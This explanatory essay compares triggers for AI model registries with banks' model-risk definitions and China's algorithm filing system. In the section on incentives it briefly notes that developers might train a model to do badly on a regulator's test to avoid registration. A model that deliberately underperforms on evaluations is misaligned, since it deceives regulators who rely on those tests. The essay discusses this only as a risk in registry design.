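# What should trigger registration of an AI model: its technique, its capability or its assessed risk

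## What a registry trigger is and what it decides

An AI model registry is an official list of AI models, kept by or for a public authority, with set information on each model. Governments already run such lists for medicines, medical devices, pesticides and chemicals. The European Union requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. That threshold is a trigger, the test for whether something must go on the list. Weight is easy to measure, but AI models have no obvious equivalent, and governments have picked very different tests for them.

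China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and later extended it to systems that generate text, images and other content. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set up a database for systems whose uses the law classes as high-risk, such as education and law enforcement. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 review of these rules by the research group Convergence Analysis, treats each choice as a sign of what the government feared: uncontrolled content in China, damage to citizens' rights in the EU, and threats to national security in the US.

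### What a registry is for and what goes in it

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a detailed design for a registry of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) in *AI Model Registries*, which shares its main title with the review. They complain that governments know only what AI developers volunteer. A registry would let officials see which models exist and what they can do. It would also help with enforcement, because an entry ties a model to a legal entity that a regulator can contact, fine or sue. Lawmakers could then write rules for particular classes of model, and civil servants would learn about the technology by running the registry.

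Informing the public ranks fifth among the aims of this design, well behind the first four. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly everything confidential, since details of a model's construction could help competitors, thieves or attackers. The public could look up only whether a given model is registered. Business customers would use this lookup because they would have to check that the models they buy are registered, and McKernon and colleagues rely on this market pressure more than on fines. The EU is more open. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the most capable or influential ones), while protecting trade secrets.

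A typical entry in the 2024 proposal would include the developer's legal name and contact details, the model's name and whether it is on the market. It would also give the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the computing used in training, and the amount and type of training data, with margins of error of 5 to 10 percent. Developers would add a general description of the model's architecture, its purposes, its security and how they monitor it after release. They would report the results of any safety or capability tests they had run, but the registry would not require them to run any.

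A registry's designers must also decide what counts as one model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and later grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose letting related versions share an entry and requiring a full new submission when a version exceeds the family's best by some margin, such as 20 percent in size. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

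As for the trigger, they suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that computers perform in training);
- the training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words, in the case of text);
- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running;
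- training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk field or has demonstrably made dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattack, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself.

They set these thresholds just above existing models so that the registry would start with the next generation. The largest known training set then held about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens, a sixth of the proposed threshold. They would have preferred to test directly for dangerous capabilities, but judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate and wanted to add such tests as they improved.

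Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. Pesticide makers in the US must register earlier, before manufacturing begins, and McKernon and colleagues concede that an AI model can also do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it. They would still wait because developers do not know early in development what the finished model can do, and many experimental models are never released.

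### Listing, duties and judgement

Listing a model in a registry is different from placing a legal burden on its developer, though the two are often conflated in arguments about triggers. McKernon and colleagues deliberately separate them in their 2024 proposal. Their registry requires no licence and imposes no mandatory safety standard, because they think AI safety standards are still too immature to enforce with confidence. A developer may release a model once it has filed the entry.

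Classification has much greater consequences under the AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

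How closely a trigger needs to track risk depends on its legal consequences. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that lawmakers should attach only light, provisional duties to a test that tracks risk crudely, and reserve burdensome duties for tests that track it more closely. For example, a trigger may be accurate enough to justify requiring a form but too crude to justify forbidding a release.

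The developer, an outside assessor or the regulator may decide whether a model meets the test, and the same wording can work quite differently depending on who decides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies alone determined whether it applied to them. The result was "widespread null compliance", in which hardly anyone filed and outsiders could not tell companies that were breaking the rule from those that had reasonably concluded they were exempt.

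The EU splits the decision between providers and the European Commission. Providers report their own models, and may argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model, bringing it into the regime by name even if it misses the general trigger. The Commission's help desk for the Act says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designation. Outside assessors were the least developed option in 2024, when Heim and Koessler found no mature group of third parties able to verify what models can do.

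### Technique, capability and risk

A technique trigger depends on how developers build a system or what kind of method it uses. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act worked partly this way, defining an AI system as software developed with any technique on an attached list. The list included statistical approaches, search and optimisation as well as machine learning (*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, 2021).

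A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. A regulator might measure this directly, for example by testing how well the model finds flaws in software, or estimate it from a proxy that is easier to measure. The rescinded American order used training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as its proxy.

A risk trigger depends on someone's judgement of how likely and how severe a system's harms are. For the EU database of high-risk systems, for example, lawmakers judged in advance which uses could do serious harm, and any system meant for one of those uses must be registered.

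Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses a slightly different division, into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Uses belong with risk in the division above because a list of dangerous uses is a single judgement about harm that applies to everybody. In practice, triggers mix these kinds. The last condition in the 2024 proposal combines a compute proxy with a list of dangerous fields. The 2021 draft combined its list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses, and Schuett thought that these two lists actually determined what the draft covered, while the term "AI" was an "empty shell".

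### Listing too much and missing too much

Any trigger will cover some models that do not matter and miss some that do. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it ought to cover. Schuett gives examples of both. A rule for every system based on reinforcement learning (training by reward signals) would be over-inclusive because it would cover programs that play games. A rule for machines that achieve their goals would be under-inclusive because it would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though such a car is dangerous. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* criticised the draft's definition of AI as over-inclusive because it would have covered "almost all existing and future software".

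Failing to list a model that matters can do more harm than listing one that doesn't. A needless entry means some paperwork for the developer and takes some of an official's time. A missing entry may do no harm, or it may mean that a government first hears of a dangerous model after the damage. Suppose *p* is the chance that a model matters, *C* the cost of listing it, and *L* the loss officials could prevent if they knew about it. Listing is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the preventable loss is ten thousand times the cost of an entry, a chance of more than one in ten thousand is enough to justify listing the model.

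This does not justify listing everything. *C* grows with every duty attached to the entry, so a trigger that suits a bare list may be far too broad for a licence. *L* includes only harm that officials would have prevented, and they would prevent less if the list were too long to read. McKernon and colleagues did not want a registry with thousands of low-risk models. Bommasani and colleagues describe the same problem in incident reporting, where overly broad criteria have sometimes made useful reports hard to find.

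Needless registrations are also easier to notice than missing ones. A developer who has registered a model needlessly knows about it and can complain, whereas a model missing from the registry usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. Regulators who adjust a trigger in response to complaints will therefore tend to narrow it, whether or not it was too wide.

### Four standards for comparing triggers

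Schuett, Heim and Koessler, and Bommasani and colleagues each give criteria for a good scope rule, and their lists overlap a good deal. Besides the two errors, four standards matter most for a registry trigger: whether outsiders can check it, whether it gives an answer before anyone uses the model, whether it stays accurate as technology changes, and whether it rewards hiding.

Outside checking matters because of cases like New York's, but researchers disagree about what can be checked. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders can repeat a capability test, while confirming a figure for training compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Heim and Koessler consider compute easier to check, because a company that rents out computing can count operations without seeing the model, whereas a capability test takes access and expertise that a regulator may not have. Much of this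 disagreement is about who does the checking, since an evaluator with access to the model is well placed to test capability and a data-centre operator is well placed to count operations.

The timing of a trigger limits what a registry can achieve. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but they can measure capability only once there is a model to test, and effects on society only after release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. A duty also cannot sensibly apply before anyone knows that it applies. Bommasani and colleagues note that it is hard to expect developers to take care over training data if they learn only after release that their model was in scope.

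A trigger can also be right when lawmakers write it and wrong three years later. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that pace, after three years a developer could match a model that was exactly at the threshold using about a sixteenth to a twenty-third of the compute, which would keep the new model well below the threshold. Meanwhile, more developers can afford to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. So a fixed threshold can come to produce both errors at once. Technique triggers can also go out of date, since nobody knows which of today's methods developers will still be using.

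The last standard is about incentives. Registration takes time and may invite further regulation, so some developers will look for ways to avoid it. Avoidance does little harm if the only way to stay below the threshold is to build a weaker model. It is much worse if a developer can keep the model as it is and change only the evidence, for example by training it to do badly on the regulator's test or by describing its risks in milder terms. Minor rules can create similar loopholes. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to group unrelated models into one "family" to reduce filings, and proposed that the strictest requirement on any member should apply to the whole family.

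### Why banks are a useful comparison

AI registries are new, so there is little evidence yet of how well their triggers work when companies have reasons to avoid them. Banks have been listing, ranking and checking their mathematical models under supervision for longer. They use these models to decide who gets a loan, what an asset is worth and how much money to hold against losses.

A model inventory is a bank's internal list of the models it uses or is developing. A tier is the risk class a bank gives to a listed model, which determines how closely staff check it. Validation is an objective check of whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, does not use the word "tier" but contains the idea. Under the guidance, a bank may do little more than identify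 and monitor a model it considers immaterial, but should examine important models much more rigorously. The guidance also calls for reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

Banks thus separate decisions that arguments about AI registries tend to merge. The inventory determines which models are listed, the tier determines how much is then required, and in validation someone other than the developer makes the judgment. The comparison is limited because a bank, not a public authority, keeps the inventory, and because the 2026 guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI. But people registering AI models would be in the same position as people at banks, who must report on their own models to a supervisor and know that a higher rating means more work.

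## How banks define a model, and what that sweeps in or leaves out

A bank has to decide what counts as a model before it can list its models. From 2011 to 2026, US banks took their definition from guidance by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that introduced it. *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), by the consultancy Deloitte, reports that a large majority of banks in the firm's early surveys of Europe, the Middle East and South Africa also used the SR 11-7 definition, usually with their own additions.

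The definition makes technique the trigger for registration. A tool counts as a model because of the kind of method it uses, regardless of how much harm it could do. Banks consider harm afterwards, when they decide how closely to check each model on the list.

### The 2011 definition, part by part

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into "quantitative estimates."

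The opening words cover more than software. A formula that an analyst works through by hand is a method, so it can be a model. The list of theories and techniques excludes very little, because almost any calculation uses a mathematical technique.

The word "estimates" narrows the definition the most. The American regulators left it undefined, but Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority later explained the idea in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). A model's output is inherently uncertain because a model simplifies the world and rests on limited observations. A prediction of next year's defaults is an estimate and can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right, unlike a total of last month's loan repayments.

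The Federal Reserve and the OCC also divided a model into three components. The input component brings in data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component turns the estimates into information that managers can use. Banks were supposed to check all three, so incorrect input data counted as a fault in the model even if the formula was sound.

A tool can be a model without using any measured data. The 2011 definition covers methods whose inputs come partly or wholly from expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. Suppose a bank asks a panel of economists to score countries for political stability, then uses a formula to convert the scores into expected losses on loans there. The formula is a model even though every input is an opinion. If the panel wrote a page of advice instead, its work would fall outside the definition, although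 the regulators still wanted banks to keep such methods under "a rigorous control process".

The regulators listed typical uses of models, including valuing assets, informing business decisions and measuring compliance with a bank's internal limits. They set no minimum size or importance for something to count as a model, though a model's importance affected how thoroughly a bank should check it.

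The inventory was to include models in use, in development and recently retired, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation. This rule matches the need for validation more closely than the size margin in the 2024 proposal for a frontier registry does, but it also makes the number of entries depend on which variations each bank's staff think need separate validation.

### Britain's wider definition

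The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, kept almost all of the American wording in its statement SS1/23. Its one large change was to allow a model's output to be "quantitative or qualitative". The statement took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Authority first proposed applying it to all firms.

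Several of the 26 respondents to the Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation asked why its draft definition of a model was wider than the one in SR 11-7. In its published reply, *PS6/23* (2023), the Authority said it wanted to include recommendation systems and other AI with qualitative output, such as a system that suggests further products to customers. It added that several other regulators, including Japan's, had already widened their definitions in the same way.

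Software that follows fixed rules makes no estimate, so it usually does not count as a model, even in Britain. But if such software is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, a firm should consider applying the relevant parts of its model controls to it. Some respondents feared that this would cover tools that nobody had treated as models. The Authority gave them two examples of the software it meant, electronic trading systems made of many interdependent parts and systems for detecting financial crime. It expects only documented controls for simpler rule-based tools.

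The provision for complex rule-based software lets a bank treat an important tool as a model even when its technique would not qualify it. This is rather like a regulator's power of designation, except that the bank makes the decision.

### The narrower American definition of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The new definition omits the word "mathematical", which was in the old one. The regulators also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

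Under the condition about theory, some rule-based software still counts as a model. For example, a bank may automatically refuse loans to applicants below a certain score. If its statisticians chose that score by studying past defaults, the rule is based on a theory.

"Complex" is harder to apply. The regulators did not define it, so each bank must decide how complicated a tool has to be to count as a model. Complexity is also one of the factors that raise a model's inherent risk under SR 26-2, so banks now assess part of a tool's risk when they decide whether to list it. Nobody has to rate the importance of a simple tool, because it is not listed, even though it can do a lot of damage if a bank uses it on every customer.

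The regulators also narrowed the guidance by bank size, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no minimum size in 2011, and the FDIC set a minimum of $1 billion in assets when it adopted the guidance in 2017. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many models or unusually complex ones.

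SR 26-2 also assures banks that departing from the guidance will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, though supervisors can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. SR 11-7 was not legally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. SR 26-2 also weakens the language on model inventories, describing them only as "common industry practice", where SR 11-7 said banks "should maintain" one.

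British supervisors widened the use of their broader guidance, SS1/23, in the same week. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), firms with approved internal models should use it from 16 April 2026 to assess how they manage their stress-test models, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis.

The table below applies the three definitions to some ordinary bank tools. Several answers are judgements, because the regulators have not ruled on these exact cases.

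| Tool | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast of loan losses | Model | Model | Model, if complex |
| Country risk score built from experts' opinions | Model | Model | Model, if complex and based on economic theory |
| Spreadsheet that adds up fees already paid | Probably not: a total is not an estimate | Probably not | Not a model |
| Program that flags any payment above a fixed sum | Not a model, by a 2021 clarification | Not a model, but needs documented controls | Not a model |
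| Machine-learning system that recommends products | Doubtful: the output is not a number | Model | Doubtful |
| Chatbot that drafts replies to customers | Doubtful: the output is text | Probably a model | Excluded by name |

The 2021 clarification comes from a statement by the US regulators on anti-money-laundering systems, which SR 26-2 also replaced.

### Generative AI outside the definition

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators left them out because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

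Britain took the opposite approach, and the principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *SS1/23* (2023) apply to models "regardless of technology". Most of the firms that commented on AI thought the principles were broadly sufficient for it, but warned that AI models can be hard to explain and may change frequently. The details still needed work two years later, when the PRA met 21 firms to discuss AI under SS1/23 (PRA, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

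There is a reasonable case for not writing detailed rules about a technology that may look different in a year. The case for leaving it off a list is weaker, since a list is one way a bank or its supervisor would find out what is changing. The American regulators evidently saw the exclusion as provisional. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future", asking in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

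Supervisors began looking into banks' use of AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026 examiners had begun asking about it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general wanted Congress to go further, whereas the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

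That autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. The OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how much human oversight it has. They need not consider how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

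This example is a reason not to use "complex" as a test for listing. A bank applying the April definition would leave out the simple agent partly because it is simple, even though the OCC thinks it could be the more dangerous of the two systems.

### Did the 2011 definition spread too far?

Those who wanted SR 11-7 replaced argued partly that it suffered from scope creep, meaning it had spread to systems it was not meant to cover. Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* that the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for US banks, called for outright repeal. In October 2025 the Institute warned the Trump administration that outdated supervisory frameworks were slowing the use of technology to manage fraud and other risks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). That same month, the Consumer Bankers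 Association (2025) said it thought the principles of the guidance should apply to banks' use of AI, but it wanted regulators to clarify how, without a comprehensive overhaul.

Senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with the Institute because they valued consistent supervision and audit. When the regulators replaced SR 11-7, one executive described "a state of mass confusion" in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*. Both sides had a stake in the rules, since the lobby groups speak for banks that pay for models to be checked and the executives run the departments that check them.

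The Institute complained in October about delay, which comes mostly from what a bank must do once a tool is on the list. Regulators could narrow the definition, or they could keep the long list and ask for less work on the unimportant entries, which SR 26-2 also allows.

There is better evidence that the 2011 definition was too broad from the start. Sullivan & Cromwell observe that the definition, read with the list of typical uses, could cover a wide range of quantitative tools, and that some banks were unsure which tools triggered the full set of obligations. In their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, the regulators explained that the definition did not cover simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor, or systems that add up cash transactions for a required report. They probably said so because banks or examiners had been treating such tools as models. In 2025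 the OCC similarly clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

These episodes show over-inclusion at the edges. They do not show that the definition's reach kept growing, which is what "creep" implies.

### What the inventory counts can show

Some published averages seem to show banks' model inventories shrinking over time, whereas they should have grown if the definition of a model had been gradually widening. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* covered 80 banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa between November 2020 and February 2021. Small banks had about 90 models on average, medium banks 170 and large banks 650. In the 2025 survey of 87 banks, Deloitte put the averages at 58, 132 and 365. For large banks that would be a fall of 44 percent.

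Most of that fall may be an artefact. Deloitte left six large banks out of the 2025 average because their inventories were so long, ranging from 1,205 to 3,774 models. The survey covered about 31 large banks. If all of them gave a count, then putting the six back raises the average to roughly 750:

(25 × 365 + 14,029) / 31 ≈ 747

The six banks together had 14,029 models, more than the other 25 combined. Deloitte's summary of its first survey doesn't mention outliers, so the old average of 650 could be comparable with either 365 or 750. Large banks' inventories may therefore have shrunk by nearly half or grown by a sixth.

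Deloitte's account of the trend is also inconsistent. Deloitte writes in the summary of its 2025 report that the number of models has "stabilised" since 2023 at banks of every size, but reports in the chapter on inventories that the numbers fell slightly at small and medium banks and rose sharply at large ones.

Even a reliable average would be hard to interpret, because banks count in different units. One bank may count a whole credit-rating system as a single model, while another counts each part that predicts a borrower's chance of default as its own model. The inventories are also incomplete, and only three-quarters of the banks in the 2025 survey had listed at least 75 percent of their models. A bank's count can therefore rise because of scope creep, meaning that the bank has stretched its definition of a model, but also because it uses more models, has found old ones, or has split one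 entry into several.

The banks now use models for a wider range of subjects. In 2025, 75 percent of them used models for environmental, social and governance matters, up from 39 percent in 2023, and more were bringing such models under their model controls. But the regulators who wrote the 2011 definition already had business decisions and compliance in mind, so a bank that starts listing a climate or fraud model in 2025 may only be applying the definition as written.

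Banks' model counts show how much room a definition leaves for interpretation. The American survey by RMA, an association for bank risk managers, found a mean of 175 models in 2024, with the biggest banks pulling the figure up. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks, found inventories of 25 to 74 models at some banks and between 2,500 and 4,999 at one very large US bank. Size explains part of this range. Yet even among the large banks in Deloitte's survey, a quarter had no more than 150 models, while one had 3,774. That bank is unlikely to do twenty-five times as much modelling as those in the bottom quarter, so some of the difference must come from how banks find, split and classify their models.

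The claim that the scope of SR 11-7 kept growing remains unproven, because none of the surveys followed the same banks for several years and recorded why each new entry appeared. Such records would provide better evidence of scope creep and let an auditor count how many entries served no purpose.

### AI tools that banks leave off the list

Omissions are easier to document. In 2024 RMA surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Of those whose banks had AI or machine-learning tools, 66 percent included them in the model inventory, down from 90 percent in RMA's 2022 survey.

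About 70 percent of the 2024 respondents used some form of AI, so the 66 percent figure comes from roughly 70 banks. With a random sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by about 11 percentage points either way, much less than the 24-point drop. But RMA published the 2022 figure without a sample size, and different banks may have answered each time. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

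The change could also have occurred without banks removing any AI tools from their lists. Generative AI spread quickly between the two surveys, so a bank that listed its machine-learning fraud detector in 2022 might have acquired a chatbot by 2024 and left it unlisted. RMA attributes the change partly to what banks were learning about generative AI and how it compares with other models.

SR 11-7 gives a bank a reasonable argument for leaving the chatbot out, because the definition covers only tools with quantitative output and a chatbot produces text. One could reply that a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, which is a quantitative estimate, but few people using a chatbot ever see those numbers. The British definition avoids this dispute by including qualitative output.

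Banks can also list tools without first deciding whether they are models. In the same RMA survey, 90 percent of banks with climate models or other climate analysis tools put them in the inventory, though only about one bank in six had any.

The European figure is a little higher. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 76 percent of the banks that used AI included it in their framework for managing model risk. Deloitte asked about the framework and RMA about the inventory, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, in both surveys a sizeable minority of banks kept at least some AI outside the system they used for other models.

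Some of these banks control AI through a separate system. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that most banks had set up AI governance committees, but that responsibility for generative AI was fragmented. A third kept no logs for their generative AI models. Because SR 26-2 excludes them by name, US banks now have a stronger reason to keep these models off the main inventory, and supervisors may have to look in several places to learn what a bank is using.

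### The Wells Fargo mortgage tool

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used a software tool to decide whether struggling borrowers qualified for a loan modification, meaning easier terms that might save their homes. The tool overestimated attorneys' fees for borrowers in foreclosure, so the bank turned away people who should have qualified. According to Mortgage Daily, the miscalculation was automated and affected loans under a federal assistance programme and loans linked to government-sponsored housing enterprises.

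In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had wrongly denied help to about 625 customers, of whom about 400 lost their homes. After a wider internal review found a related error, the bank raised its estimates in November to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. Reuters' *Wells Fargo sees second underwriting error* (2018) and Fortune (2018) both report these figures. Some of the 545 customers might have lost their homes even with a modification, so the tool may not have caused every foreclosure.

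The earliest affected cases date from March 2010, a year before SR 11-7. The bank corrected the original error on 2 October 2015, as WFAE (2018) reported, but the related one continued to affect borrowers until the bank introduced new controls at the end of April 2018.

Whether each definition would have covered this tool depends on how it worked, and the press accounts give few details. It may have forecast what the bank would lose by foreclosing and compared that with the value of a modified loan, or it may only have added up fees and debts and checked the total against a fixed limit.

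SR 11-7 would clearly cover a tool that made forecasts. It would probably also cover one that only added up figures, because the legal fees of an unfinished foreclosure are an estimate and the regulators named credit underwriting as a common use of models. The fee figure was an input, so the bank should have validated it with the rest of the tool. Yet the errors affected borrowers for eight years, and SR 11-7 was in force for seven of them. Press coverage did not establish whether Wells Fargo had listed the tool as a model. Either the bank failed to apply a definition that was wide enough, or it listed the tool and still did not find the mistake in time.

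The British definition would have covered the tool even more clearly, because it includes qualitative outputs, such as a decision that a borrower does or does not qualify. If the tool had only followed fixed rules, the bank would still have needed documented controls, and would have had to consider extra ones if the tool was complex and important to business decisions.

Under SR 26-2 the tool's design matters much more. A complex forecasting tool built on economic theory would still be a model, but a tool that only added up fees and applied fixed rules would not. A bank could also list the main tool but leave the faulty fee calculation off the inventory by treating it as separate, simple arithmetic.

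Another limitation of the 2026 guidance in a case like this is its definition of model risk. SR 11-7 defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences", and SR 26-2 narrowed this to adverse financial consequences. The law-firm notice *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* reports that Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for compensation, a trivial sum for a bank of its size. Most of the harm fell on borrowers. A bank that measured a tool's importance by its own possible losses could have put this one on the list and still rated it unimportant.

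## AI registers that list techniques

Banks look at the method when deciding what counts as a model, and governments have tried a similar approach with AI. China runs a filing system for named types of algorithm. The European Union drafted a list of AI techniques in 2021 but dropped it before the AI Act became law. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, singled out models trained mainly on biological data.

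### How China's filing system works

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, name five classes of algorithm, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022): those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions. The list ends with "and other such", which leaves regulators room to add to it.

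These classes describe what an algorithm does more than how it is built. A shop could rank its products with a neural network or a simple formula, and either would be a ranking algorithm. The classes are still closer to technique than to capability or risk, because an algorithm's class doesn't depend on how well it works or how much harm it could do.

A provider has to file only if its service also has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The 2022 rules do not define these phrases. A 2018 regulation on security assessments uses the same wording for services such as forums, chat groups and live streaming, and for others that let the public express opinions or could mobilise people. This second condition is a rough judgement about risk, so China's trigger combines technique and risk. The risk is mainly political. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes information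 control as a central goal of China's rules on algorithms and AI.

Providers must file within ten working days of launching the service. They must give their name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to publish. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app.

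China extended the duty to synthetic media in January 2023. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, these rules cover the generation of text, speech, music, images and virtual people, and both the company offering the service and the company supplying the technology must file. Rules for generative AI followed later that year. The April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required providers to file before offering any generative product to the public, but the final version restored the condition about public opinion. McKernon and colleagues note that the synthetic media rules already covered most of these algorithms.

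### From filing to testing

The generative AI rules refer back to the 2022 filing procedure, but officials apply them quite differently. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing was largely a formality. Generative AI offered to the public went through a second, much harder process, in which the company gave officials test accounts before launch and sometimes retrained the model several times until the officials were satisfied. Companies also handed over their lists of blocked keywords and the questions they had used to test the model.

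Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes firms as merely registering their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view in the case of generative AI, since officials could keep a product offline. Although a company could not formally fail, it could be stuck revising its model for a long time.

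China therefore imposed a far heavier duty for almost the same trigger. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough process for high-risk models. Applications that only call a model already on file now go through a lighter process and register with a local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

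These totals leave out the older algorithm filings, which are more numerous. Companies now make both kinds of filing on one website. It replaced the algorithm filing system on 9 November 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

### What researchers learned from the public entries

The regulator published its first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. They came from companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and the public part was usually a single page, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Even such short entries are useful in bulk. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected 3,739 records of generative tools up to April 2025, 3,234 of them from the synthetic media filings. The records list each tool's name, owner and province, and usually include a short description and whether the tool serves businesses or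 consumers.

The collection includes DeepSeek's language models, a tool that writes minutes of video meetings, a customer service chatbot and an algorithm that makes dance videos. A tool for writing minutes seems unlikely to mobilise society. In practice, the condition about public opinion seems to mean little more than that outsiders can use the product, and Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes applied it to products meant only for businesses.

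The number of entries is a poor guide to who is building advanced AI. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, because they run many apps, and DeepSeek had three. Of the 3,739 records, 971 include the term "large model", but Trivium China suspects that most of these tools are lightly adapted copies of other developers' models.

Local subsidies inflate the list further. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, studied more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that dozens of cities paid companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $715,000) for each filing. Under the 2022 rules, the largest fine for filing false information is 100,000 yuan, a fiftieth of the top subsidy. Some companies therefore have good reason to file a product that hardly matters, whereas most discussion of registries assumes that developers will try to stay off them.

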